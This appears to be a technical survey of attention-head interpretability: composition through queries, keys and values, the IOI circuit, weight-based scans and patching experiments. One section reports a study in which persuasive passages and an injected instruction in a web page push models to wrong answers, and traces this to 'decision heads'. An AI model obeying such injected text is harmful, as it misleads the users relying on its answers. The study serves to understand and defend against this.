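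The OV matrix does not always copy, either. When Claude 3.5 Haiku checks whether a banana is yellow, one group of heads attends from the color to "banana" if the two fit, and writes a feature for plausible properties. Another group attends to "banana" if they clash, and writes a feature for discordant statements. Kamath and colleagues replaced "yellow" features with "red" ones in these heads' queries, and the model's answer changed from "Yes" to "No". The QK matrices determine which group responds, and the OV matrices convert that response into a feature that marks the statement as plausible or discordant.

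### Which parts of the induction account generalize?

| Circuit | Routing signal | Side entered | Role of the later head's OV matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical induction | Preceding token | Keys | Copies the attended token |
| IOI, inhibition heads | Location of the first "John" | Mainly values | Passes the location on |
| IOI, name movers | Location and name to avoid | Queries | Copies the attended name |
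| Two-layer IOI model | First layer's output | Queries and values | Passes on first-layer information |
| Later years | Starting year, from early MLPs | Values | Carries the year forward |
| Masked diffusion | Neighboring token | Queries and keys | Copies the token, less precisely |
| Rhyming induction | Sound at the end of a line | Keys, probably also queries | Promotes another line break |
| Checking a color | Fit between color and object | Queries and keys | Writes a verdict |

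The most widely shared feature of these circuits is an earlier component that writes a signal a later head's QK matrix can use to choose a position. It is also common for the final head to copy. Luger and colleagues found that the OV matrix of a head that selects answers to multiple-choice questions always copied, while the features that attracted its attention varied with the kind of text. The color-checking heads are the clearest exception.

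Some circuits cannot use the keys to route information the way the induction head does. In a model that processes text from left to right, a token's key can contain information only from that token and earlier ones. Induction works within this limit because A comes before B. In IOI, the repetition comes after both candidate names, so the signal has to enter through the query.

V-composition can also carry routing information, so routing is not limited to the other two kinds of composition. The inhibition heads receive the location of the first "John" through their values, and the model uses that location only to direct the name movers' attention. In this circuit, routing information passes through keys, then values, then queries before the model copies "Mary".

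## What do scans of trained weights show about queries, keys and values?

Researchers found the links in the IOI circuit one at a time by path patching, using sentences written for the purpose. A weight scan scores every pair of heads without any sentences, so the IOI links are a useful test of what it can find. In most scans so far, earlier heads' outputs overlap more with later heads' queries and keys than with their values. But some scores identify the IOI heads best through values, and scans detected the circuit's main value link only when researchers scored single directions within a head.

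### The highest-scoring pairs

Yamagiwa and colleagues first tried the projection kernel on a two-layer attention-only model. From the heads' behavior, they identified two previous-token heads in the first layer and two induction heads in the second. The kernel for keys was large only between each previous-token head and the stronger induction head. The composition score was large for only one of those two pairs and fairly high for many others. The kernel distinguished the pairs more clearly here, but it was low for the other induction head, so either that head gets its keys from somewhere else or the kernel missed a link.

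Researchers listed the 20 pairs in GPT-2 small with the highest kernels for each side and checked them against the heads' roles in the IOI circuit.

- **Queries.** Inhibition head 8.10 overlaps strongly with name mover 9.6 and with two backup name movers, which copy the name when the main name movers are disabled. This agrees with the patching experiments.
- **Keys.** Previous-token heads 4.11 and 5.6 overlap strongly with induction heads, as in the two-layer model.
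- **Values.** Only one pair, 10.0 and 11.3, connects two heads with known roles.

Patching showed that duplicate-token and induction heads affect the inhibition heads mainly through values, so both connections ought to be in the value list. *Every Component Is a Lookup* recovered them, but neither is among the top 20.

The composition score's top pairs were harder to interpret. They involve 46 heads, 30 of which have no known role in the circuit, and they often join distant layers, such as layers 1 and 11 for values. Every later layer can read what an early head adds to the residual stream, so distance alone is not a sign of error.

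A high kernel doesn't have to involve routing between tokens either. Yamagiwa and colleagues looked for hubs by recording which partner gave each head its highest kernel. Head 4.7 ranked first both as a source for later heads' keys and as a receiver through its own values. It is an identity head, in which each token attends mainly to itself, so it moves almost nothing between positions. It can still change the vector at a position before later heads form their keys there, but the same information might also reach those heads directly through the residual stream, so it is unclear what 4.7 contributes. Identity heads were also hubs in BLOOM-560M.

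### How well do the scores find the IOI heads?

In a more systematic test, Yamagiwa and colleagues ranked all 9,504 pairs and measured how early the 36 heads with annotated roles appeared. They used the area under the precision-recall curve, where precision is the share of the heads found so far that are annotated, and recall is the share of the 36 found so far. A perfect ranking scores 1. A random ranking in GPT-2 small would score roughly 0.25, the share of all heads that are annotated, because each head appears in the same number of pairs.

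They repeated the test on two other small models, BLOOM-560M and Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct. The entries give the results for queries, keys and values in that order.

| Score | GPT-2 small | BLOOM-560M | Qwen2-0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projection kernel | 0.446, 0.451, 0.289 | 0.358, 0.283, 0.164 | 0.247, 0.369, 0.137 |
| Composition score | 0.227, 0.352, 0.215 | 0.151, 0.157, 0.114 | 0.140, 0.275, 0.156 |
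| Simpler composition score | 0.245, 0.359, 0.305 | 0.266, 0.261, 0.145 | 0.152, 0.379, 0.135 |
| Linear CKA | 0.337, 0.323, 0.409 | 0.135, 0.136, 0.193 | 0.096, 0.093, 0.088 |
| Procrustes similarity | 0.328, 0.269, 0.428 | 0.133, 0.140, 0.169 | 0.089, 0.101, 0.084 |

The projection kernel has the best average in every model. Its result for values is always lower than its results for queries and keys, and in GPT-2 small it is barely better than chance. The composition score in GPT-2 small is no better than chance for queries or values.

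With the last two scores, linear CKA (centered kernel alignment) and Procrustes similarity, values become the most informative side in GPT-2 small. Linear CKA compares the directions two matrices use and how strongly they use them. Procrustes similarity measures how closely one matrix matches another after the best rotation of its head's internal coordinates. In BLOOM-560M both scores are again highest for values, but only slightly, and in Qwen2-0.5B both are low for every side. The GPT-2 small results show that the choice of score can reverse the order of the sides, but they aren't enough on their own to conclude that values are the best place to look.

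The difference between CKA and the composition scores suggests why. Apart from a centering step,

CKA = (simpler composition score)² × √(r_a r_b),

where r_a and r_b are the effective ranks of the earlier head's output matrix and the later head's reading matrix. Suppose two pairs both have a simpler composition score of 0.05. If the effective ranks are 50 in one pair and 10 in the other, CKA is 0.125 for the first and 0.025 for the second. CKA therefore favors heads that spread their strength evenly over many directions.

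A scan can score well on this test by finding the right heads, even if it pairs them wrongly. If the IOI heads happen to have unusually even output and value weights, CKA could find them without detecting any links between them. The kernel's results have the same weakness, but the kernel's top pairs for queries and keys include links that patching has confirmed.

Heads with the same role also tend to use similar subspaces. Yamagiwa and colleagues compared weights of the same kind, such as two heads' query matrices, and measured how well each score identified pairs of heads with the same role. The kernel averaged 0.047 and the composition score 0.013. Both averages are low because such pairs are rare; only 15 of the 10,296 pairs, for example, consist of two induction heads.

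### Looking at single directions within a head

By scoring one singular component at a time, Merullo and colleagues found the query link from inhibition head 8.6 to mover head 9.9 and a value link that is missing from the kernel's top 20. Two components of duplicate-token head 3.0 stood out in its connections to the inhibition heads.

The kernel's failure to detect this link is unsurprising. Sharing exactly two directions raises the kernel of otherwise random subspaces only from 5.3 to about 7.0. Query subspaces within a layer average well above that, at 12.0, without any communication. Two shared directions can therefore easily go undetected, even if they carry everything the later head needs.

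Merullo and colleagues then tested whether the components matter when the model runs. First, they set one singular value of the weights to zero. Removing the highest-scoring component of an inhibition head generally lowered the mover head's preference for the correct name by 7 to 14 percent, but editing head 7.3 alone had little effect.

They replaced the entire output of inhibition head 8.10 with a multiple of one component's output direction. They used 200 sentences, half with the correct name first and half with the repeated name first. Scaling the direction one way made the mover head avoid the first name, and scaling it the other way made it avoid the second, whichever name was correct. The component therefore carries information about a name's position, as the earlier patching experiments had suggested.

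To test the value side, they added vectors from the plane spanned by head 3.0's two components to the residual stream at one of the names, just before the inhibition heads. This also changed which name the mover head avoided, while adding directions from random heads or other components did not. The result is good evidence that the plane carries information about duplicates, but weaker evidence that this information travels through the values, because the added vector can affect the inhibition heads' keys as well as their values.

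Interventions on a subspace can mislead by activating a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. To check for this, Merullo and colleagues patched only the inhibition components between matched sentences. The logit difference fell by 97.5 percent, and the model switched to the other name in 35 percent of cases. These components, chosen from the weights, came fairly close to a direction that other researchers had earlier optimized for this task, which reduced the logit difference by 111.5 percent and switched the name in 45.1 percent of cases.

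The inhibition components also matter outside the IOI task. In one test, each prompt listed several objects, then repeated all but one, and GPT-2 small had to name the missing object. Merullo and colleagues set three inhibition components to values associated with the correct object's place in the list. Accuracy rose from 64 to 86 percent with three objects, and with eight it reached about 51 percent, close to the unmodified model's accuracy with four. This shows that these directions control which item the model retrieves, although it isn't a usable fix because the experimenters had to know the correct position beforehand.

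They found no comparable component for the key-side link they examined, from a previous-token head to an induction head. This may be because an inhibition head can indicate "first name" or "second name" along a single direction, whereas a previous-token head has to distinguish thousands of possible tokens and probably needs many directions. The projection kernel adds up overlap across the whole subspace, which suits the second case and would help explain why it does well on keys. The kernel also detected the narrow query link from head 8.10, so the division isn't strict.

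### A count of all pairs without IOI labels

IOI labels cover a few dozen heads. Wang's scan uses no labels and counts how many head pairs in seven models have composition scores above or below chance. It compares each pair with random rotations that preserve both heads' singular values. The table gives the percentage of pairs at least two standard deviations above chance, followed by the percentage at least two below.

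| Model | Queries | Keys | Values |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 61, 27 | 55, 34 | 25, 65 |
| GPT-2 medium | 62, 20 | 54, 28 | 25, 58 |
| GPT-2 large | 70, 15 | 63, 23 | 32, 51 |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 48, 33 | 40, 39 | 24, 57 |
| Pythia-160m | 65, 16 | 50, 27 | 21, 63 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 52, 12 | 55, 14 | 27, 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 50, 10 | 84, 4 | 31, 50 |

In all seven models, more query and key pairs lie above chance than below, although the difference for keys in GPT-Neo is only one percentage point. More value pairs lie below chance than above. Before training, only 2 to 3 percent of pairs were that far from chance in either direction, so the pattern is learned.

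Value pairs score above chance less often than key or query pairs, but when they do, the margin is about as large. In GPT-2 small, the median margin among above-chance pairs is 15 standard deviations for values, 16 for keys and 18 for queries.

Yamagiwa and colleagues found that the overlap of outputs with queries, keys and values alike was far from random. Their finding need not conflict with this one, because they measured how much the whole distribution of kernels differed from the random one, and that difference also grows when many pairs score below chance. The two studies use different scores as well, so we can't simply use one to correct the other.

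It is not known why so many value pairs lie below chance. One possibility is that heads that copy tokens benefit from ignoring what earlier heads have added to those tokens. Models learn the below-chance pattern relatively late. In two Pythia models, 61 to 84 percent of query and key pairs were above chance within the first thousand training steps, and none were below. Below-chance pairs first appeared between steps 1,000 and 4,000, and their number grew until the end of training.

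Part of the high overlap for queries and keys probably reflects directions that many heads use. *Linear Predictability of Attention Heads in Large Language Models* (2026) tracked the directions shared by heads within each layer of OLMo-2 7B during training. It counted them as the sum of the ranks of the heads' matrices minus the rank of those matrices combined. At the first checkpoint, the heads in a layer shared fewer than five directions. Overlap then grew fastest among keys and more slowly among queries, while it stayed nearly flat among values. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* likewise found that the subspaces heads read through their OV matrices overlapped about as much as random ones or slightly less, even after weighting by real activations.

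Random rotations don't account for directions that many heads share. Wang therefore selected links by comparing each pair of heads' score with the typical score of pairs on the same side and the same number of layers apart. This left 1,051 of GPT-2 small's 28,512 possible links. Previous-token head 4.11 was the strongest source for the keys of every induction head.

Wang then divided the heads into groups whose members had many links to each other. One group of 30 contained all five induction heads, and replacing the outputs of the whole group with constants eliminated 94.7 percent of the model's ability to benefit from repeated random tokens. Replacing the outputs of only the five induction heads eliminated 60.8 percent, and doing so for random groups eliminated a median of 1.9 percent. The scan evidently found heads that matter for induction but that the usual behavioral test misses. However,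 the groups combine all three kinds of link, so this result doesn't favor any one kind.

### Following one subspace into queries, keys and values

A more direct comparison would take a subspace with a known role, compute its read fraction for each later head's query, key and value weights, and divide each fraction by the value expected by chance.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* comes closest to this test. It found that only query alignment correlated with the measured coupling of ten later heads. But this correlation across heads does not show that queries read more of the signal than keys do.

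Sun and colleagues worked backward from the direction that the keys of a "decision head" read when a persuasive passage changes a model's answer. The outputs of heads several layers earlier aligned with this direction better than the outputs of heads in the layers just before it. Patching also generally had the strongest effects in those earlier layers. This agreement supports the key-side account, but the calculation follows only the keys, and it is not based on weights alone because it includes derivatives through the layers in between.

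Wang pooled the directions used most by the embedding and unembedding matrices and by all heads' query, key, value and output matrices, then chose the two most related to position. Deleting the two-dimensional subspace they span removed 82 to 96 percent of the benefit from repetition in six models. The damage extended beyond induction. In the three Pythia models, the loss on ordinary text rose by 8.1 to 9.7 nats. A uniform guess among 50,000 tokens has a loss of only 10.8 nats, so these models could barely predict text at all. In GPT-2 small the loss rose by 1.6 nats, which makes it the better case to study. Because the method weights every matrix equally, its results don't show whether queries, keys or values read this subspace most.

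Changes during fine-tuning give another, less direct comparison. *Substrate Asymmetry in User-Side Memory* (2026) trained small updates to a model's attention weights to store a user's persona. The average update size was 0.668 for query matrices, 0.558 for output matrices, 0.354 for value matrices and 0.331 for key matrices. This fits the idea that a persona mostly changes what heads attend to. But update sizes don't measure overlap with any particular subspace, and many recent models have smaller key and value matrices, which would tend to make their updates smaller.

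### Is the value side weaker, or harder to detect?

Whether queries or keys give stronger results varies by model. The projection kernel finds IOI heads about equally well using queries or keys in GPT-2 small, better using queries in BLOOM-560M, and better using keys in Qwen2-0.5B. In Wang's scan, queries have a larger share of above-chance pairs than keys in five models, while keys have the larger share in the two largest Pythia models.

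The IOI labels partly explain the kernel's poor results for values. Yamagiwa and colleagues added about ten heads to the original annotations because they behaved like previous-token or induction heads, and the best-known link between those two types runs through keys. The circuit's name movers receive their main signal through queries. The circuit has fewer value links, and at least one of them uses only two directions. If a scan found many value links for other tasks, this test would not count them as correct.

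But labels can't explain Wang's results, which don't use any and show less overlap through values than through queries or keys in all seven models. So a typical pair of heads probably does overlap less through values. A few strong or narrow value links can still matter a great deal, such as the one from head 3.0 to the inhibition heads.

Expectations can also bias a scan toward a familiar mechanism, whether a researcher or an AI system does the scanning. In *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026), Claude had to identify what attention heads do from weights alone. In every run it looked for K-composition by comparing composition scores with those of random matrices, as Elhage and colleagues had done. In a model trained on Python, the weights did not show which first-layer head attended exactly one token back, so Claude had to guess, and its five attempts did not agree.

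The projection kernel may also miss structure specific to values and outputs, because it does not depend on how a head pairs the directions it reads with the directions it writes. For example, two heads could read from and write to the same plane, with one copying every vector in the plane and the other rotating it by 90 degrees. The kernel between the read and write subspaces is 2 for both heads, even though applying the first head's OV matrix twice gives the same result as applying it once, while applying the second head's matrix twice reverses every vector in the plane.

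Feng and Li (2026), in *Scaled Idempotence in Transformer Attention*, looked for heads of the first kind. Writing T for the OV matrix, they measured how close T² is to a multiple of T with a squared cosine,

⟨T², T⟩² / (‖T²‖_F² ‖T‖_F²),

where ⟨A, B⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries. This gives 1 for the copying head and 0 for the rotating one. In six models with 2.8 to 235 billion parameters, 4 to 8 percent of heads scored at least 0.9. Pairing output matrices with the wrong heads' value matrices never produced a score that high.

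Feng and Li then scrambled the pairing of directions within 7,304 heads from nine models, leaving all singular values and principal angles unchanged. The median score fell from 0.336 to about 0.0001. The kernel between each head's read and write subspaces is the same before and after the scrambling, so it can't detect what was lost. They studied how a head's values relate to its own outputs, so it would take a separate test to find out whether links between different heads have similar hidden structure.

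A circuit with more value links would test the scores more fairly. Yamagiwa and colleagues suggest the GPT-2 small circuit for completing years, but its value links start from early MLPs, which their scan leaves out.

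## Within a head, does behaviour change because attention moves or because the values change?

Weight scans can't show whether a head's attention or its values change from one prompt to another, so researchers patch the attention pattern and the values separately. Published results differ. When a persuasive passage changes a model's answer to a multiple-choice question, a shift in attention explains most of the change in the heads responsible. When a model responds to how often a symbol appears, changes in the values usually explain more. Much of this difference is probably due to how researchers pair their prompts.

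### Why the two recoveries need not sum to one

A head's result is its attention pattern multiplied by its values. This is A₁V₁ on a clean prompt (run 1) and A₂V₂ on an altered prompt that leads to a different answer (run 2). Each patch copies activations from run 1 into run 2, and its recovery is the share of the difference between the two answers that it restores.

The difference between the head's two results has three parts:

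A₁V₁ − A₂V₂ = (A₁ − A₂)V₂ + A₂(V₁ − V₂) + (A₁ − A₂)(V₁ − V₂).

A pattern-only patch restores (A₁ − A₂)V₂, and a value-only patch restores A₂(V₁ − V₂). Neither restores the product of the two changes, which can be large and have either sign.

In the next table, a head puts all its attention on one of two positions, and each value is a number measuring support for the correct answer. The head's output is 1 in run 1 and 0 in run 2.

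| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Pattern-only recovery | Value-only recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either change is enough | Attends to position 1, values (1, 1) | Attends to position 2, values (1, 0) | 100% | 100% |
| Both changes are necessary | Attends to position 1, values (1, 0) | Attends to position 2, values (0, 0) | 0% | 0% |

So it isn't safe to measure one recovery and credit the remainder to the other part.

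A further complication is that the rest of the model responds nonlinearly to a head's output. Sun and colleagues split the output of one head in Gemma-3 12B into two perpendicular parts that sum to the whole. Patching the parts separately changed the probability of the correct answer by +80.0 and −0.8 percentage points, but patching the whole output changed it by only +65.9.

### The case for attention

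The persuasion study by Sun and colleagues is the best evidence that changes in attention can account for most of a change in behaviour. They gave four open models 489 factual questions with four options each. Each question had a persuasive version, in which a passage before the options argued for a particular wrong answer, and a clean version, with a neutral sentence in place of that passage. Persuasion overturned 34 to 63 percent of correct answers, depending on the model.

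The patching experiments used only cases in which the model switched to the promoted option and had a clear preference in both runs. Each experiment replaced the output of a single head or MLP with its value from the clean run. Most components had almost no effect, but the "decision heads", one in each of three models and two in Qwen3 4B, had a large effect.

A decision head mostly copies, and its outputs form four clusters, one for each answer option. In Llama-3 8B, Sun and colleagues multiplied the average vector of each option's tokens by the head's OV matrix. The result had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the head's output when it selects that option, and a much lower similarity with its outputs for the other options. The matching option also had the highest similarity in the other models, though less clearly in some.

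If a head copies whatever it attends to, moving its attention should be enough to change the answer. Sun and colleagues tested this by inserting the clean attention pattern into the persuasive run and leaving the values alone. They repeated the test on a second task, in which the model chose the best of four web pages, one of which contained an added instruction to choose it. The table shows how many percentage points each patch added to the probability of the original answer.

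| Decision head | Questions, pattern only | Questions, full output | Web pages, pattern only | Web pages, full output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B, 17.24 | 42.1 | 47.4 | 31.9 | 32.1 |
| Gemma-3 12B, 29.11 | 56.9 | 65.9 | 22.9 | 27.5 |
| OLMo-2 7B, 18.19 | 27.1 | 36.4 | 21.3 | 21.1 |
| Qwen3 4B, 24.29 | 19.9 | 28.0 | 13.4 | 13.9 |
| Qwen3 4B, 24.31 | 28.2 | 36.0 | 10.5 | 10.3 |

Patching the attention pattern alone achieves 71 to 89 percent of the full effect on questions and 83 to 102 percent on web pages. The gap between the tasks may be partly due to what the patch covered. On questions, it restored attention only over the list of options, so it could not undo changes in attention to the persuasive passage, whereas on web pages it also covered the documents.

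Sun and colleagues did not run the opposite test, inserting clean values while keeping the persuasive attention pattern. The missing 11 to 29 percent on questions could therefore come from the values, from the product of both changes, or from attention outside the list of options.

They also looked for what moves the attention. For a head attending from the final position i, they approximated the score of position j with one query direction u_q and one key direction u_k:

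s_ij ≈ (u_q · x_i) × (u_qᵀ W_QK u_k) × (u_k · x_j).

If we ignore position, only u_k · x_j differs between the options, so the option whose tokens have the largest component along u_k gets the most attention. This approximation is fairly good. On new prompts, the position it ranked first received, on average, at most 0.07 less attention than the position that actually received the most.

The direction u_k also controls the answer. Sun and colleagues removed it from the decision heads' keys, then added it back at the last token of one option, at a strength of eight standard deviations. Models then chose that option in 56 to 90 percent of cases, compared with 25 percent by chance. Random directions had no effect. Steering the values instead left the rate at exactly 25 percent, but this did not fairly test whether values matter because it did not restore the values from a clean run.

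Keys and values at an option's last token are computed from the same residual-stream vector, so persuasion changes the input to both. The decision head's key weights carry that change into the keys, but its value weights seem to extract mainly which option the token belongs to, which persuasion does not change.

Changing only the keys can also make a model harder to persuade. Sun and colleagues trained a rank-two correction to the decision heads' key matrices. Accuracy under persuasion rose by 12 to 41 points, and the models kept about 95 to 96 percent of their answers to clean questions. The same correction in randomly chosen heads did almost nothing.

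### The case for values

The clearest results for values come from a much more artificial task. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (Li, Khargonekar and Shen, 2026) tested Pythia-410M, a small open model, on prompts with 200 symbols, each B or C, followed by 50 copies of A. It compared prompts containing 50 Bs with prompts containing 150, measuring the difference between the logits of two arbitrary answer words, "various" and "successful", neither of which was correct.

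They searched for small sets of heads that carried the effect of the count. For some of these heads, they then patched the attention pattern and the OV side separately, at the final position only.

| Order of symbols | Heads tested | Pattern-only match | Value-only match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bs first | 10.2 | 0.35 | 0.88 |
| Cs first | 19.6, 20.2, 13.5 | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| Alternating | 17.3, 10.2, 15.10 | 0.12 | 0.92 |
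| Random | 17.3, 14.7, 19.14 | 0.18 | 0.85 |

Unlike a recovery fraction, the match score penalises overshooting. If the original difference is Δ and a patch changes the output by Γ, the score is 1 − |Δ − Γ|/|Δ|. A patch that restores 80 percent of the difference scores 0.8, and so does one that restores 120 percent. The two scores add up to more than 1 in every row, and Li and colleagues warn against reading them as shares of the whole effect.

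The values clearly account for more of the change in behaviour than attention does in three of the four orderings, but the evidence is limited. Every ordering except the random one uses a single fixed prompt for each count, so its scores come from one pair of prompts. The ordering in which attention accounts for more also uses three entirely different heads, which are only a quarter of the set that Li and colleagues selected for it. We therefore can't tell from this comparison whether the order of symbols or the choice of heads made the difference.

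The heads that Li and colleagues found this way affect a more natural task, in which the model read 16 short reports, such as "the item is open", and decided which of two states had more support. Removing eight heads chosen only from symbolic prompts lowered accuracy by 8.2 points, compared with 0.8 for random heads from the same layers. They did not separate the effects of attention and values on this task.

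Retrieval from long texts gives a different reason to look at values. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (Gema, Alex and Minervini, 2026) studied questions whose answer the model must infer from a relevant sentence. A head might attend to "Eiffel Tower" but write "Yuki", the name of the person the question asks about. Earlier detection methods miss such heads because they select heads that attend to the same token the model then produces.

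Their method, LOCOS, measures how much a head's output from position j raises the logit of the correct answer y:

φ_j = A_ij u_yᵀ W_OV x_j,

where u_y is the unembedding vector of y. It then compares the total for the relevant sentence with the total for the rest of the text, adjusted for length. In their illustration, one head gives "Eiffel Tower" 30 percent of its attention but contributes nothing to "Yuki". Another gives it only 8 percent and contributes 1.3 logits. A ranking by attention would choose the wrong head.

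Gema and colleagues tested the ranking by ablating the top 50 heads in Qwen3-8B. They scored each answer from 0 to 1 by its overlap with the reference answer.

| Heads ablated | Overlap with reference answer |
|---|---|
| None | 0.401 |
| Top 50 by the best earlier method | 0.292 |
| Top 50 by attention, with the same comparison between sentence and text | 0.148 |
| Top 50 by LOCOS | 0.000 |

About half of the improvement over the earlier method therefore comes from the comparison with the rest of the text, and the other half from including the OV matrix. The benefit of the OV matrix varies by model. It was large in Qwen3-32B, but the two rankings did about equally well in Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3.1-32B. In Gemma-3-27B, ablating 20 heads chosen by attention did more damage than ablating 20 chosen by LOCOS.

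These results show that attention alone can be a poor guide to which heads matter, but they don't show that values change between prompts. LOCOS scores a head on one prompt at a time, and φ_j includes the attention weight. Gema and colleagues also ablated each head by replacing its query with an average one, which directly changes only where the head attends. Although the heads were chosen for what they write, retrieval failed because they no longer attended to the right place.

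### Does the architecture matter?

The same task can involve attention shifts in one model and apparently not in another. Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, showed five vision-language models pictures of objects in the wrong color, such as a blue strawberry. In separate questions, they asked what color the pictured strawberry was and what color a strawberry usually is.

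Patching head outputs between the two questions revealed a small group of heads that help the model answer from general knowledge. Removing these heads changed 68 to 96 percent of its answers from general knowledge, but at most 7.5 percent of its answers about the picture.

Lietzow and colleagues then measured how much the identified heads attended to the image. In Qwen-VL and LLaVA-NeXT, the share of the heads' attention on the image was on average 0.19 to 0.24 higher when the question was about the picture. In PaliGemma, the average barely changed, and the heads put 50 to 90 percent of their attention on the image under both questions. They conclude that PaliGemma's heads respond to a change in the content at the positions they attend to.

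This is plausible, but they did not patch attention patterns and values separately. They also summed attention over the whole image, so a head's attention could shift from the strawberry to the background without changing the total.

The paper doesn't explain why PaliGemma differs, but its attention mask is a likely reason. Qwen-VL and LLaVA-NeXT process their input from left to right. If the image comes before the question, the vectors at image positions are identical for both questions, so a head can take something different from the image only by attending differently. PaliGemma lets image positions attend to the question, so the values there can change with the question.

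### Can the choice of prompts decide the result?

The answer depends heavily on which two prompts are compared, as the induction head from the earlier three-token example shows. Given "A B C A", the head attends to position 2 and predicts B. Two different edits to the prompt make it predict C.

| Altered text | Attention | Change in values | Patch that restores B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A C B A | Stays on position 2 | Position 2 holds C instead of B | Value-only |
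| A B C B | Moves from position 2 to position 3 | None at either position | Pattern-only |

The head has the same weights and performs the same algorithm in both cases, but its behaviour looks entirely value-driven when we swap B and C and entirely attention-driven when we change the last token.

The published studies differ in much the same way. Sun and colleagues kept the options and their order unchanged, so the head could copy nearly the same content in both prompts and its attention had to change. Li and colleagues put different symbols at the same positions, which directly changed the values.

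A head could respond to the count without moving its attention. Suppose it attends equally to all 200 symbols, and each B contributes 1 and each C contributes 0. Its output is 0.25 with 50 Bs and 0.75 with 150. The attention pattern is the same in both runs, so a value-only patch recovers the whole change in output. This resembles the alternating and random orderings, where the tested heads attended broadly over the symbols.

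Summing attention by symbol would hide this. Li and colleagues report that, in the ordering with Bs first, attention to the Bs minus attention to the Cs rose by 0.42. A head that always spreads 42 percent of its attention evenly over the 200 symbols would produce the same increase, because more of the positions now contain Bs. Comparing attention position by position avoids this problem.

The task matters too, since choosing one of four options seems to require selective attention, while estimating a proportion does not. But no study has varied the task, the architecture and the pairing of prompts separately. A useful experiment would apply both patches to the same heads on two sets of prompts, one that changes the content at fixed positions and one that changes only what the model has to find.

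### Where did the change begin?

Even a clear result for one head doesn't show where the change started. Suppose an early head attends to "red" in run 1 and "blue" in run 2, and copies the attended word to position j. A later head attends to j in both runs and passes the word on. For the later head, a value-only patch recovers 100 percent of the difference and a pattern-only patch recovers nothing. For the early head, the results are reversed.

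The IOI circuit works somewhat like this, since the location that the inhibition heads receive through their values depends on where earlier heads attended.

If two prompts have the same token at a position but the values there differ, an earlier head must have moved the difference there, since MLPs can't move information between positions. That head may have shifted its attention, or it may have copied from a position whose content had changed. Fixing every attention pattern, as in the frozen-pattern ablation of 2021, would show how much of the change remains when no head can shift its attention.

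In the persuasion study, Sun and colleagues worked in the opposite direction, tracing a late attention shift back to what earlier heads wrote. They removed the name of the promoted answer from each persuasive passage, for example replacing "Christopher Columbus" with "a person", and kept the versions for which the model answered correctly again. They then patched the outputs of eight earlier heads, at the option tokens, between the named and unnamed versions. This closed 12 to 72 percent of the gap in the probability of the correct answer, depending on the model and the direction of the patch.

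Two further experiments tested whether earlier layers act through the decision heads' attention. Holding the decision heads' attention patterns fixed while patching an earlier layer removed much of the patch's effect. Copying only the patterns produced by the patch into an otherwise untouched run reproduced much of that effect.

The weights agree with this result, since the layers where patching mattered most also tended to align best with u_k. The composition score behind that comparison is

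‖u_kᵀB‖ / ‖B‖_F,

where B is the earlier head's W_OV multiplied by a matrix that approximates the effect of the layers in between. Sun and colleagues compared layers with one another and not with random directions, which would score about 1/√4,096, or 0.016, in Llama-3 8B.

They patched the earlier heads' complete outputs, so it is still unknown whether those heads attended to something new or copied different content from the same position. The two versions of the passage differ only in the name, and several of the earlier heads attend strongly to that name, so a change in their values is at least as likely as a shift in their attention.

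## When do weight scores mislead?

An overlap score compares two weight matrices, but in a running model the signal between two heads also passes through normalization, often through MLPs, and sometimes through a softmax that divides attention among positions. Leaving out these steps may only add noise to the scores, but in some cases it affects queries and keys differently from values, which can distort conclusions about how heads route information.

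### A connection in the weights may go unused

A composition score is the same whether the later head depends on the earlier head's output for every prompt or for hardly any. Direct interventions can distinguish these cases.

In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) compared the two kinds of evidence in an attention-only model with two layers of eight heads. Each input contained two labeled images of handwritten characters, then an unlabeled image from the same class as one of them. The labels were random in each sequence, so the model had to find the matching image and copy its label. It was right 99.99 percent of the time.

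They removed groups of first-layer heads in two ways. One kept the second layer's attention patterns fixed, so any damage had to come through the values. The other kept the second layer's values fixed, so any damage had to come through the queries or keys.

| First-layer heads removed | Accuracy with patterns kept | Accuracy with values kept |
|---|---|---|
| Three previous-token heads | 99.85% | 69.87% |
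| The other five | 34.27% | 99.32% |
| All eight | 55% | 11% |

The previous-token heads evidently work through the second layer's attention, and the other five heads through its values. But removing all eight heads did less damage through the values than removing only those five. Singh and colleagues suggest that the previous-token heads' output also reaches the values, where it can interfere. A weight score would count this path as a connection, even though it does not help the model.

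The composition scores picked out the most important links, one through keys and one through values, but Singh and colleagues found them "way noisier" overall than the ablations. Part of the noise probably comes from the model's small size. Its residual stream has 64 dimensions, which would normally give each head eight. Even if heads use all eight with equal strength, the squared score of two unrelated heads varies by about 15 percent around its average, compared with 2 percent in GPT-2 small.

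Ablations can mislead too. As in Xu's experiments, removing previous-token heads one at a time hid the importance of some. Their roles became clear when Singh and colleagues removed all but one first-layer head.

### Adding activations to the weights

Another remedy is to check which of the possible signals a head uses on a given prompt. Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, look for low-dimensional signals that cause a head to attend from one token to another. Writing W_QK as a sum of singular components σ_k u_k v_kᵀ splits the attention score, apart from scaling, into one term per component:

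s_ij = Σ_k (x_i · u_k) σ_k (v_k · x_j).

Since x_i and x_j are sums of the outputs of earlier components, one can also calculate how much each earlier head or MLP contributes to each term.

A large contribution to a position's score doesn't necessarily affect attention, since the same amount may be added to every position's score. The conference poster *Why do attention heads attend where they do?* therefore uses "relative attention", the score of the attended position minus the average score of the others. Suppose there are four positions, and one singular component adds 6 to every score while another adds 3 to the score of position 2 only. The first component supplies two thirds of position 2's score, but position 2's relative attention of 3 comes entirely from the second. Removing the second component lowers the attention on position 2 from 0.87 to 0.25, while removing only the first doesn't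 change the attention on any position.

The method finds the smallest set of singular components that accounts for the relative attention, then the smallest set of earlier components that wrote the signal.

Relative attention is linear, so it is easy to split into parts, but it can count contributions that barely affect actual attention. Suppose the attended position and another position both score 4, and the remaining two score −2. Lowering those two scores to −6 raises relative attention from 4 to 6.7, although the attended position receives about half the attention in both cases.

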